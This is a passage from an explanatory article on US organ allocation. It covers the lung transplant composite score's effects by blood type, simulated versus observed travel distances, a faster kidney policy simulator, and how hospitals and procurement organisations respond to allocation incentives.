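|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1,371 | 696 / 754 | 62.7 / 58.1 |
| A | 1,023 | 728 / 679 | 30.8 / 34.9 |
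| B | 319 | 228 / 218 | 9.0 / 9.7 |
| AB | 90 | 73 / 73 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Total | 2,803 | 1,725 / 1,725 | 104.5 / 104.6 |

The repair shifted risk from type O to type A without reducing the total. If equal numbers survive under the old and new points, a utilitarian who counts survivors has no preference between them. Anyone with an alpha above zero prefers the new points because they narrow the gap between the two blood types. The death rate falls from 4.6% to 4.2% for type O and rises from 3.0% to 3.4% for type A. Lyden and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, since changes in donor supply could explain part of the difference.

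The repair also changed the effect of height, which the committee hadn't adjusted. Before the repair, a patient 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 65% higher than a similar patient 160 cm tall. Afterwards, it was 42% higher. In a composite score, adding points for one attribute reduces the relative weight of all the others, and it is hard to predict which patients will move up or down as a result.

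### Projected and observed results

The projections of travel distance differed widely. These are median distances in nautical miles from donor to transplant hospital:

| | Old rules | New score |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and UNOS analysis, patients from 2009–2011 | 167 | about 175 |
| SRTR simulation, patients from 2018–2019 | 195 | 353 |
| Observed, three months before and after the start | 193 | 344 |

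The observed figures come from *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, published by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network. SRTR's projection was within 3% of the observed distance, while the bend of the MIT and UNOS curve was at about half that distance. The curve's older data probably explain much of this gap, because they date from years when lungs went first to patients in the donor's local area.

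Papalexopoulos and colleagues warn that their predictions could become less accurate as policies move away from the existing median distance. They thought the 10% weight was safe from this problem, but the actual distance nearly doubled. The curve that first pointed to 10% therefore had its bend at far too short a distance. The committee had SRTR's figure before the board voted, so it wasn't misled about distance.

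HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that after one year, the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant had dropped by 29%, and the transplant rate had risen by 16%. The 29% drop lies between the two projections, although they counted only deaths. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the score from other changes, such as a larger supply of lungs.

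Longer journeys haven't had an obvious effect on survival. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found the same six-month survival after transplant as under the old rules, and no clear trend in deaths or transplants by hospital size or region. Shin and colleagues note that the two-year report also showed similar short-term survival.

### A faster simulator for kidneys

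For kidneys, a team from MIT and UNOS cut the time needed to simulate one year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, using the same underlying model (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025, *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*). They simulated 50,000 policies. Simulating one year of each on a single computer would take 34 years at the old speed and about nine days at the new one. The team then highlighted four policies that balance the objectives differently, and committee members could explore the results on a website.

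The kidney committee used the MIT analysis to narrow its options before asking SRTR for a second round of official simulations (OPTN, 2023). At a meeting in July 2023, the committee considered patients whose immune systems would reject 99.5% to 99.9% of donors. It said slightly less access for this group might be tolerable if the change gave them the same access as other hard-to-match patients.

The goals changed in September 2023, when the OPTN's board told the committee to reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused and the number that bypass the ranked list. The existing simulations couldn't predict either. SRTR tested nine new combinations of models, and the best one reproduced the main patterns in unused kidneys, but none could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend on ice. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes the rules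 as still in development, more than three years after the committee first asked the public about its priorities. MIT planned to resume its optimisation that spring. There is no public sign that the new rules had taken effect by late 2026.

Faster computation solved the problem that had slowed earlier committees, but this committee still had to decide which goals to include, and the new goals still needed models.

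### When hospitals respond to the rules

The simulators also assume that hospitals will keep making decisions as they did before the rules changed. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, argue that this assumption can undermine the whole approach, because hospitals treat patients differently under new rules.

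Their clearest evidence comes from heart transplants. In 2018, new rules divided heart patients into six priority tiers, based partly on the device supporting the patient's heart. Patients with a temporary balloon pump went into the second tier, while those with a durable implanted pump went into the fourth. The share of patients with a balloon pump then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Balloon pumps carry risks, including bleeding, so some patients may have received a worse treatment because it moved them up the queue.

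Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may instead be using the device to correct the ranking when they see danger that the official measure misses. Both explanations are also possible for the lung data. In the first three months of the new score, the number of patients whose hospitals requested exceptions to their calculated points rose from 38 to 120. Hospitals may have been gaming the score, but type O patients, the group that the faulty points had harmed, received a disproportionate share of the exceptions.

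A continuous score has no tiers, so a small change in treatment no longer moves a patient past a whole class of others. But hospitals still supply the data used to calculate the urgency rating. That rating rises very steeply for patients with only days to live, so a hospital could gain the most by making a very sick patient look slightly sicker. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on data that hospitals can influence, and auditing cases at random.

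The organisations that recover organs also respond to incentives. They may skip the ranked list if an organ would otherwise spoil, in which case even ideal weights do not determine who gets it. In 2021, federal officials began to monitor these organisations more closely for wasted organs. The share of kidneys that bypassed the list rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. After officials began to scrutinise the practice in 2025, the rate of such exceptions fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

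Anagnostides and colleagues agree with the MIT and UNOS team that people should judge outcomes and let a computer choose the weights. They criticise the OPTN for asking the public to compare attributes in pairs and deriving weights from the answers. In a recent survey about hearts, this method produced a weight of 13.9% for people who had once donated an organ. Very few patients are past donors. Fewer than ten joined the lung waiting list in the first 18 months of the new lung score, which gives them a weight of 5%, and all of them got a transplant. The survey respondents may have wanted to reward donors or encourage donation, but the resulting weight is a poor measure of how much priority they think such a small group needs.

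However, asking people about outcomes would not stop them from answering strategically. Small rural hospitals tend to gain from wider sharing, and urban hospitals from local sharing. An urban hospital that wants to keep nearby organs can ask for a low limit on travel distance as easily as it can ask for a high placement weight.
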